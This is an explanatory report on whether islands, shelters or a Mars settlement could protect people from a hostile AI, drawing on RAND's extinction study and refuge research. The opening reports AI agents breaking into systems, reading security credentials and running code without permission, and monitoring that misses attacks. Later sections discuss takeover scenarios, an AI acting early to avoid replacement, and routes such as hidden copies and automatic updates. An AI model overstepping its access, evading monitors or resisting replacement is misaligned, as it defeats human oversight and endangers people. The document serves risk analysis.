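Even a fast response depends on detection. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. An AI might also disable the monitoring. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's internal systems and could read credentials from its security monitoring tool. An off switch is therefore safer on separate equipment. NASA similarly used a separate program to cut off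 Remote Agent on Deep Space 1.

Special hardware could make cutting the network more effective against a rogue AI. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorization. If the authorization expired every day and the chips had to renew it online, disconnecting a data centre would stop the copies of the AI inside it within 24 hours. The defenders' own chips would also stop working if they were cut off, unless the defenders could renew the authorization offline. The scheme would also require countries to build the mechanism into all advanced AI chips and to prevent an AI from bypassing it.

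Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the department could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend.

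The bill was still in a House committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, more than three times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

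The bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but this attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even a broader law would work only on computers that the developer can still control. If a model had copied itself onto machines in other countries, the developer could shut down every system it owned, as ordered, and those copies could keep running.

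## Islands and shelters as refuges from catastrophe

If governments can't contain a hostile AI, some people may try to isolate themselves from it. Nobody has tried this against an AI, but several Pacific islands tried it against influenza in 1918, and their death rates differed enormously.

### Five days of quarantine

American Samoa and Western Samoa (now Samoa) are about 50 kilometres apart. In 1918 the same ships served both, and people often travelled between them. Late that year the Talune, a steamer from New Zealand, brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, Fiji and Tonga. According to *Pacific island societies destabilised by infectious diseases*, Western Samoa's military governor had received no special instructions about the disease. Around a fifth of Western Samoa's population died. New Zealand, which governed the territory at the time, later apologized for letting the ship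 dock. In the apology, quoted by the New Zealand public health organization PHCC, it called the epidemic preventable.

American Samoa began a strict quarantine on November 23, 1918. Passengers and crew had to spend five days under observation before going ashore, and no influenza got in while the rule was in force. When the disease arrived in 1920, the territory recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. At Western Samoa's death rate, it would have lost about 1,760 people.

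*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared the two Samoas with other places in the region. It defined a quarantine as strict if everyone on board a ship was monitored for at least a day before anyone could leave.

| Place | Border control | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
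| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | Nothing systematic | About October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | Late 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None against influenza | Late 1918 | 220 |

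Fiji and Tahiti let passengers ashore if they had no symptoms. This failed to keep influenza out because people can pass it on a day or two before they feel ill. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* describes the same mistake at Cape Nome, where a health officer ended a steamship's quarantine early because nobody on board seemed sick. Alaska was remote and had been warned, but the disease spread there.

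Quarantine doesn't explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand had no systematic border control, but its death rate was about a thirtieth of Western Samoa's. McLeod and colleagues suggest that poverty, crowding and earlier immunity may have mattered, and that the virus may have weakened before it reached the places that delayed its arrival. They doubt that remoteness alone was enough to prevent outbreaks, because they found only one area in the South Pacific, Fiji's Lau and Yasawa islands, with no reported outbreak by 1922.

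Air travel has since made islands easier to reach. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* called timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. During Covid-19, governments showed that they could still close their borders if they were willing to stop flights. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194.3 elsewhere.

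A place with land borders can also be a refuge from a pandemic. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, give the example of Western Australia, which shares land borders with the rest of the country. By January 18, 2022, it had recorded 49 Covid-19 cases per 100,000 people, while New South Wales had recorded about 8,000. Baum and Adams call a refuge "open" if it permits some contact with the outside and "closed" if it permits none. A closed refuge is safer from infection, but it can't trade with or help people outside.

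### Which islands score best

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states, all with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They judged each in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. ScienceAlert reports that Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A later ranking, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14 indices and put the same three countries in the same order. Both rankings are meant to identify places that could preserve a technological society, so being remote isn't enough for a high score.

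In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight around the world, and crops would fail even in countries that no bombs or refugees had reached. Boyd and Wilson took each island nation's normal food production and subtracted the losses that climate and crop models predict. They then excluded every nation left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

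In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 island nations passed. The table shows these five and, for comparison, the Philippines. The figures come from a preprint, and some differ in the published version.

| Island nation | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | Production in the worst case | People it could feed per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 4.3 |
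| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 1.6 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 1.4 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 1.3 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 0.4 |

Australia and New Zealand do well because the ocean moderates their climate and they normally export large amounts of food. In the same models, the United States would lose about 99% of its crop calories.

An industrial society needs more than food to keep running. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only oil refinery and moves nearly all its food by road. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade it could decline to something like eighteenth-century farming. New Zealand's isolation is therefore partly a weakness in a nuclear winter, because its diesel has to be shipped a long way.

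These rankings could be a misleading guide to surviving a hostile AI. Boyd and Wilson's nuclear winter profile counts internet use as a strength, because people need to communicate in an emergency. Iceland does very well, with 99% of its people online, but those connections would also give a hostile AI a way in. New Zealand is thousands of kilometres from most of the world's population, but some of its major banks keep operational data on computers abroad.

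Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on seven hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, but not AI. They found no place resilient to all seven. Australia came up most often as resilient, though they caution that a small group of researchers who focus on Australia and New Zealand wrote many of the relevant papers.

The review's findings on cyberattacks are probably the most relevant to AI. Ukraine returned its power grid to manual control after Russian attacks disrupted the digital parts, and older grids are more likely to allow this. But the review also found that wealth and a large industrial base help in most catastrophes, and rich industrial countries tend to rely on digital systems. A ranking for AI catastrophes might therefore move Vanuatu up and Iceland down.

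### Bunkers, submarines and an island with 3,000 sheep

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, discuss refuges that could keep a much smaller group alive independently of the Earth's surface, such as ones deep underground or in space. These refuges would protect people from both the catastrophe and any dangerous survivors, but they are difficult to build. An underground refuge has to get rid of the heat that its people and machines produce, so Baum et al. suggest laying networks of pipes or building near running groundwater or in ice. They also suggest making food chemically, since the refuge can't rely on farmland.

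Existing shelters are meant to support people for months or a few years. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reports that an American nuclear submarine typically carries over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland's communal bunkers hold 4.5 months of food, and the private shelter company Vivos planned for a year's supply. Another company, Radius Engineering, says its shelters can protect people for six months to five years.

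In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green argue that islands suit long but fairly weak catastrophes, while submarines and bunkers suit short, intense ones. They therefore recommend combining the two kinds of refuge. A submarine crew could wait out the worst of a nuclear war underwater, then dock at an island with supplies and start rebuilding.

Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, off the main shipping routes and preferably out of reach of aircraft. It has a harbour, farmland, a mountain where people could escape tsunamis and between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a research station and 3,000 sheep. It has no airport, and a return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. It has no large trees, so survivors who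 couldn't bring or grow timber might never be able to build a ship and leave.

Recent work has focused on diseases that an island couldn't keep out. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), considered a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. *The four pillars* gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They might survive in soil or dust and spread around the world within months, and turning away ships wouldn't stop them if they arrived on the wind.

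For this case, Patel and colleagues propose shelters with positive air pressure. A fan pushes filtered air in, so air leaks out through any gaps and carries germs away from the people inside. They consider such defences plausible but assume that the government acts quickly and the public cooperates, and they recommend building prototypes to test how well the shelters work. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* describes a cheap version, a plastic bubble with several air filters in a row. It is meant to keep people alive until efforts elsewhere make it safe to come out, but after an AI takeover there might be nobody elsewhere to make those efforts.

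### Too much damage or too little

Beckstead is sceptical about refuges in general. He describes building one as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then help civilization recover when nobody outside could do so alone. In most catastrophes, one of the last two conditions would not hold. An earthquake leaves plenty of survivors outside. Beckstead calls a runaway AI a case of "overkill" because he thinks it would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors in the refuge.

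Turchin and Green reply that the probability of a catastrophe falls quickly as its severity rises, which makes a refuge more likely to survive any given one. Suppose a disaster makes the outside world deadly, and the chance that it is still deadly halves every six months. Half of such disasters would end within six months and another quarter within a year, so a shelter with a year's food would outlast three in four.

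That reasoning works for volcanoes because the length of an eruption doesn't depend on how much food people have stored. An AI might know how much food a shelter holds, and if it wanted the people inside dead, it could keep the outside deadly for 13 months, longer than the food would last.

### Three conditions for isolation to work

Isolation protected American Samoa because influenza was carried only by people, became less dangerous with time and could not seek out people who had not been infected. The table shows whether other hazards share these three properties.

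| Question | Pandemic | Nuclear winter | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it travel only with people or goods? | Usually, though birds, soil or dust can carry some germs | No, soot spreads through the atmosphere | No, it can also use data links and its own machines |
| Does it fade with time? | Usually | Yes, over some years | Only if it runs out of something it needs |
| Does it leave missed survivors alone? | Yes, unless someone is spreading it on purpose | Yes | Only if it can't find them or doesn't think they are worth the effort |

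Nuclear winter fails the first test but passes the other two, so the best refuges from it are places with spare food. Keeping strangers out might protect a country's food supply, but it would not prevent the cold.

A hostile AI could fail all three. Even an island with no data links would need rules for imported goods. American Samoa's five-day quarantine was long enough because people infected with influenza usually fall ill within a few days, but a program hidden in a generator's control system could stay inactive for ten years. A refuge would have to inspect its imports better than anyone can at present, or refuse all electronics indefinitely.

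In 1918, warnings could also reach the islands by telegraph or radio before the virus arrived by ship. A refuge from an AI could not count on being warned in time, because a hostile program can travel over the same links as the warning and may arrive first.

Time might help the AI more than the refuge. Influenza didn't become better at crossing water while American Samoa kept it out, but an AI with factories and research laboratories could become far more capable over ten years. People on an island would by then mostly have older equipment and fewer spare parts.

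On the third test, Turchin and Green also think an AI might not bother with small, remote groups, at least at first. RAND has studied in detail whether an AI could find and kill every such group if it tried.

### An AI that fails after the first blow

Refuges could still save people if an AI caused a catastrophe but did not remain a threat afterwards. For example, an AI might start a nuclear war by feeding false warnings to one side, and lose most of its own computers when the power grids failed. People in Australia would then face a nuclear winter and a collapse of trade. Refuge planners already study these hazards, and stored food, fuel and seeds would help against them no matter who started the war.

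Turchin and Green also describe a large army of military drones that starts attacking people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. A remote island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. Although this is an AI hazard, it fades with time because the drones can't resupply themselves.

An engineered disease could lead to a similar outcome. If an AI that still depends on human maintenance released a disease that killed nearly everyone, its computers might stop within months. People in a shelter with filtered air and a year's food could come out to find both the disease and the AI gone.

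An AI that planned carefully would wait until it no longer needed human workers. The case for refuges therefore depends partly on AIs making mistakes or being pressed to act early. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might act despite a poor chance of winning, because it would have no chance once it was replaced.

Even a small chance that the AI later fails could make refuges worthwhile. Suppose an AI attack would kill everyone outside refuges, the AI has a 10% chance of failing within a year, and a refuge has a 50% chance of lasting that long and then recovering. Building the refuge would raise humanity's chance of surviving the attack from zero to 5%. Turchin and Green think even a one percentage point improvement is worth having, especially since they saw no workable solution to a danger as large as unsafe AI.

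However, some people might survive without a new refuge. Beckstead points out that the world already has submarines, bunkers and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. If those groups would survive most of the attacks after which the AI later fails, a new refuge would add much less than 5%. He suspects the same money would do more good if governments spent it on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Preventing an AI from gaining control would also protect people outside the refuges.

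### Coming out again

If the AI is still running after the first year, a refuge preserves humanity's future only if someone can later rebuild outside the AI's power, and rebuilding is hard to hide. A few families herding sheep on Kerguelen might not pose a threat the AI cared about. If their descendants had shipyards, radio transmitters and chip factories, the AI would have a reason to reconsider leaving them alone.

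Small groups would also take centuries to reach that point. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that 100 people can't support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. If 100 survivors grew by 2% a year, which would be fast for a community without modern medicine, they would need about 465 years to reach a million. At 1%, they would need more than 900 years. The AI would have to remain absent or uninterested throughout.

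A larger refuge could recover much faster. Turchin and Green think New Zealand alone could repopulate the Earth within several centuries without losing its knowledge, though Boyd and Wilson's findings about fuel and spare parts suggest this is optimistic. But a country of five million people with roads, ports and lit cities would be one of the first places an AI noticed. A refuge small enough to escape notice would struggle to rebuild.

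Survivors would also have trouble knowing whether the AI was gone, because finding no trace of it in one place wouldn't rule out a copy running elsewhere. For example, a solar-powered data centre in a desert might keep working long after the grid had failed. If people salvaged old computers to recover medical textbooks or engineering plans, they might restart a copy themselves.

People in a refuge would be safer with records they can read without a computer. Turchin and Green recommend storing seeds, books and data on the most promising islands. They also mention the Long Now Foundation, which has made disks engraved with text and drawings that people can read with a microscope.

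## RAND's study of whether an AI could reach every isolated community

The 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could kill every human on Earth, including people in the most remote places. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on shutting down the internet, described the work for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

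The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction if anyone survived.

They looked at three dangers that people already see as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and a heated climate.

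### Where isolation helps and where it doesn't

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. If an AI spread the warheads evenly over the Earth's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Jamaica.

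A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But it matters how the survivors are distributed. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a town of 20,000 would have two people left, while an island of 2,000 that kept the disease out would still have everyone, along with their boats, fields and doctor.

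The team concluded that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, as American Samoa did in 1918. The AI would have to infect those communities or kill them some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

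Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

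| Scenario | RAND's verdict | What isolation does |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Helps, because there are too few warheads to hit every community |
| Engineered disease | Extinction can't be ruled out | Helps most, because the AI has to reach each isolated group separately |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Gives no protection, because the gases spread through the whole atmosphere |

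A sealed shelter would delay the effects of the gases, but one with five years of supplies would be little use against heat that lasts for centuries.

These verdicts may understate the danger, because an AI could combine several methods. The report's example is a less deadly disease followed by nuclear strikes on the places where people survive. Twelve thousand warheads are too few to hit millions of towns and villages, but they would be more than enough if a disease had left only a thousand inhabited places. The AI would still have to find those places. According to the report, a small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

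### Four things an AI would need

According to the RAND team, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- **The objective:** it would have to aim at extinction, because none of the three scenarios could wipe people out by accident.
- **Control of physical systems:** it would need access to things like missile launchers or chemical plants.
- **Persuasion and concealment:** it would have to get people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
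- **Survival without people:** it would have to keep running after its human maintainers were dead.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things.

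The AI's ability to survive without human maintainers is the most important item on the list for isolated people, because they would still be alive when the power stations lost their staff. According to the RAND report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down." An AI that lost its electricity during a pandemic couldn't send anything to islands where people were still alive.

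Even with electricity, the AI's hardware would wear out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could practise every step before it attacked, but AI Impacts thinks an AI learning to run a chip factory would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals.

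If an AI needed only 1% of the world's chips at a time, however, it could store the rest, replace each working chip as it failed, and keep going for 500 years or more, provided the stored chips didn't decay. It would need robots that could repair solar panels and each other, but not a chip factory.

An AI's dependence on human maintainers gives isolated people some protection. Once the AI can maintain itself, they are safe only as long as it can't reach them or leaves them alone.

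### How soon an AI could do without people

That protection would end with what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, calls a "self-sufficient AI population". In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes this as AI systems that, with their robots, mines, factories and power stations, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026, she thought such a population was more likely than not within ten years.

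The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of AI no longer needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was about 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots mainly need better brains or better bodies. Cotra thinks the brains are probably the bigger problem, and AI is improving quickly. Lee points out that a robot isn't much use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. He also thinks if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra expects future AIs could learn such work by trial and error, or companies would already have trained them to do it.

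RAND has since paid more attention to robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from acting for a hostile AI. Most of those robots would presumably be in warehouses, homes and city streets, so they would threaten a city like Los Angeles long before they threatened a remote island like Kerguelen.

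An AI that was not yet self-sufficient might keep some people alive to work for it. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, he said, somebody has to be at that mine. An AI that depended on these workers would have a strong reason not to release a disease or gas that could also kill them, and its restraint would protect people on remote islands too.

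### Taking control first and killing later

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, argued that an AI would be unlikely to start by killing everyone, because people who seize power seldom do. For example, the Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, the Observatory wrote, an AI could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan."

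This reply weakens several of the obstacles that RAND identified. If the inspectors worked for the AI, it wouldn't have to hide a chemical plant from them. It could spend fifty years building robots to replace its human workers, and another fifty searching the mountains. A commenter objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction, and because controlling a population doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. Someone replied that a ruler can order one part of the population to kill the rest, as has happened in many genocides.

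The Observatory also criticized RAND for assuming that a future AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack. Scenarios like RAND's can show that extinction is possible but can't rule it out, because a more capable AI might think of a different kind of attack.

The Dutch example applies less well to distant communities. After the surrender, Germany controlled the Netherlands but not the Dutch colonies. Batavia, in the Dutch East Indies, stayed out of enemy hands until Japan invaded in 1942. Similarly, an AI that ruled the world's cities by threatening them would still have to send something to an island that ignored its threats. However, Germany was fighting other countries and lost the war within five years. An AI with no rivals could take as long as it liked to reach the island, provided its goals didn't change.

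### Would an AI bother with remote survivors?

Some forecasters think an AI might never go after the last few people. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, describes their argument from a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Many people already live in remote and harsh places, and these forecasters, like Turchin and Green, thought an AI might ignore them as harmless.

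Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a reason to doubt this in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks an AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all. That gives an AI good reason to worry about a country with chip factories, but only a weak reason to attack an isolated community of 45 people.

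But an AI could kill harmless people without targeting them. The AISafety.info article argues that an AI in control of the world could expand its industry very quickly, with side effects that would reach everyone. If the AI started with humanity's present energy use, about 20 trillion watts, and doubled it every year using nuclear fusion, its waste heat after ten years would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A simple calculation that ignores clouds, ice and other feedbacks gives roughly 10°C of warming. Remote islands would warm too. This casts doubt on RAND's claim that an AI would have to aim at extinction, because an AI that already ruled the world might cause it as a by-product.

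Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. So even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive could be enough for an AI to spare them.

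Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks AIs could pick up such a preference in many ways, but he worries about several AIs fighting each other. A delay of a few days would barely matter to an AI without rivals, but in a war it could decide who gets most of the resources. He considers such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

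In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that extinction risk to industrial expansion, and most of the rest to the takeover itself and to AIs that actively want people dead. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

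Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects far more deaths after a takeover, around 89% of people on average. He thinks people facing boiling oceans would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. This argument seems less likely to apply to a remote group, which might not learn about the war in time to join it. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of its actions as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into something more like a hallucinating or malicious character. An AI like that might hunt down harmless people even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

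### Alive but with no say

Christiano's argument about resources is a reason to think isolated people might survive, but not that they would stay free. Greenblatt points out that preserving the Earth would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in a shelter while it wrecked the planet. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might therefore move the inhabitants of a remote island into a shelter, where they would depend on the AI for air, food and permission to leave.

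Researchers who study threats to humanity's future usually count some outcomes of this kind as disasters too. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian scenarios as well as extinction. Levin's forecast groups extinction with an outcome in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions.

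An AI could also leave people where they are and restrict only a few things. One of Soares's commenters argued that the AI could have enough resources to assign several superintelligent AI police officers to every human. The people of a remote village might then farm, marry and elect a mayor without interference, and notice the AI only when someone tried to build a computer or an ocean-going ship.

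North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a present-day example of a community that survives partly because a much stronger power leaves it alone. Its people live by their own rules and drive visitors away, and the Indian government bans outsiders from approaching. The islanders had no part in making the ban and couldn't stop India from changing it.

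## A human settlement on Mars as protection from AI

Mars would be a far more expensive refuge than any island, but Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, wants to build a city there. Musk has argued for years that settling a second planet would make human extinction less likely, though he hasn't always thought it would help against AI.

### What Musk and Hassabis said

Musk's original argument for settling Mars doesn't seem to have included AI. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk wanted to reach Mars to preserve human consciousness in case of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who told him to add AI to the list. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

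In this version, Hassabis gave Musk one more reason to leave Earth. In other accounts, he was objecting to the plan. Gizmodo Australia quotes a New York Times report in which Hassabis said that Mars would work as long as superintelligent machines "didn’t follow and destroy humanity on Mars, too." Hassabis later told the Guardian much the same story. According to Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, he said AI would probably figure out how to get to Mars as well. That article dates the meeting to 2014, but Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January of that year, so 2012 is more likely.

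Musk seems to have accepted the objection at first. When a CNBC interviewer suggested in June 2014 that people could escape hostile robots by going to Mars, he replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

By March 2023, according to Isaacson, Musk was wondering how long people had to build a lasting colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilization on Earth. He said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing" and that he was also starting an AI company because he needed to make AI safe.

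On July 25, 2026, Musk answered a critic on X who thought he had overlooked threats that could spread from Earth. *Musk on Mars* (2026), an article by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, quotes his reply: "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars." Musk argued that the difficulty of travelling between planets reduces those dangers. Basenor lists a rogue AI among the threats that this difficulty would hold back, but Musk doesn't mention AI in the quoted reply.

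In December Musk made a more modest proposal. He told Tablet magazine, according to the Russian state news site Vesti, that people should store archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. This time he named loss of control over AI as a threat, along with natural disasters and world war, and he warned that a collapse could set technology back by centuries.

An archive on the Moon is much easier to maintain than a city because it doesn't need air or food. But survivors who had lost centuries of technology couldn't fly there to read it, so the archive would have to broadcast its contents to anyone who still had a radio. The broadcast would mainly help if the AI had stopped working, because an AI still in power could jam it.

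### Months for a ship, hours for a program

Musk's point about the difficulty of travel holds for anything that has to go by ship. Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars about every 780 days, or 26 months. Spacecraft normally leave near that time to save fuel, and the trip takes about six months. That is long enough for most infectious diseases to cause symptoms, which is partly why *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, calls spacecraft "natural quarantines."

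Suppose an AI takes over the Earth and wants to send armed robots to Mars. Launch windows open every 26 months and the trip takes about six, so the robots would arrive after six to 32 months, or 19 on average. However, the windows exist to save fuel. An AI with all of Earth's rockets could use more fuel and launch at another time, and its robots wouldn't need food, air or gentle acceleration. A craft that averaged 100 kilometres per second, much faster than today's Mars missions, would cover a 200-million-kilometre route in 23 days.

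Software can be transmitted to Mars without waiting for a launch window. The table compares transmission times for a one-terabyte AI and a 10,000-word letter of 60 kilobytes, excluding the light delay of at most 22 minutes.

| Speed of the link to Mars | Time to send the AI | Time to send the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kilobits per second | 127 years | 4 minutes |
| 6 megabits per second | 15 days | 0.08 seconds |
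| 25 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 267 megabits per second | 8.3 hours | 0.002 seconds |

The data rate of a real link would vary with the distance between Earth and Mars because a signal spreads out as it travels. Mars is roughly seven times farther from Earth at its farthest than at its closest, so a receiver on Mars picks up about a fiftieth as much power at the farthest point. If the data rate falls in proportion to the power, a link that carries 267 megabits per second at the closest approach carries about 5 megabits per second at the farthest.

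One inexpensive defence would be for settlers to use a receiver limited to 2 kilobits per second, the speed of the slowest link in the table. They could still exchange letters with their families, but sending them a large AI would be impractical. The limit would also delay useful files, and a one-gigabyte software update would take 46 days. It wouldn't stop small malicious programs, since a ten-megabyte one would arrive in 11 hours. A letter that persuaded someone to commit sabotage would take minutes.

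Even with a fast link, the AI's files do nothing until a powerful enough computer on Mars runs them. A one-terabyte model typically needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a small early base might not have them.

But an AI could get a program running without the owner's agreement. The base might install updates from Earth automatically, or its receiver might have a flaw that lets a message take over the computer. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers without permission. An AI could also hide a copy of itself in a program that designs medicines, and offer that program to a settler whose child is sick.

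### Robots that arrive before the people

An AI might not need to send itself, because SpaceX's plans would put capable machines in space before the settlers. In *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026), Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, says, "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up." In July 2026, SpaceX applied to launch 100,000 satellites, partly to supply computing power to AI devices on Earth and the Moon. Cantrell expects robots to rely on these central computers instead of each carrying a powerful AI.

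Musk forecasts that there will be more AI computing capacity in orbit than on Earth within five years, according to Ma's *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (2026). He plans to launch the first AI satellites in 2027 and land on Mars within five years, according to Wall Street observations' *Musk reveals SpaceX's latest blueprint* (2026). Gizmodo reports that he has also told staff at xAI, his AI company, that he wants to see a launcher on the Moon "shooting AI satellites into deep space."

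Computers near Earth couldn't steer a robot on Mars in real time, so robots building a city there would probably need powerful computers on Mars or in orbit around it. The city would then have the chips that a small base lacked, along with a power supply and thousands of robots. A hostile AI that got into those computers could delegate tasks to local agents.

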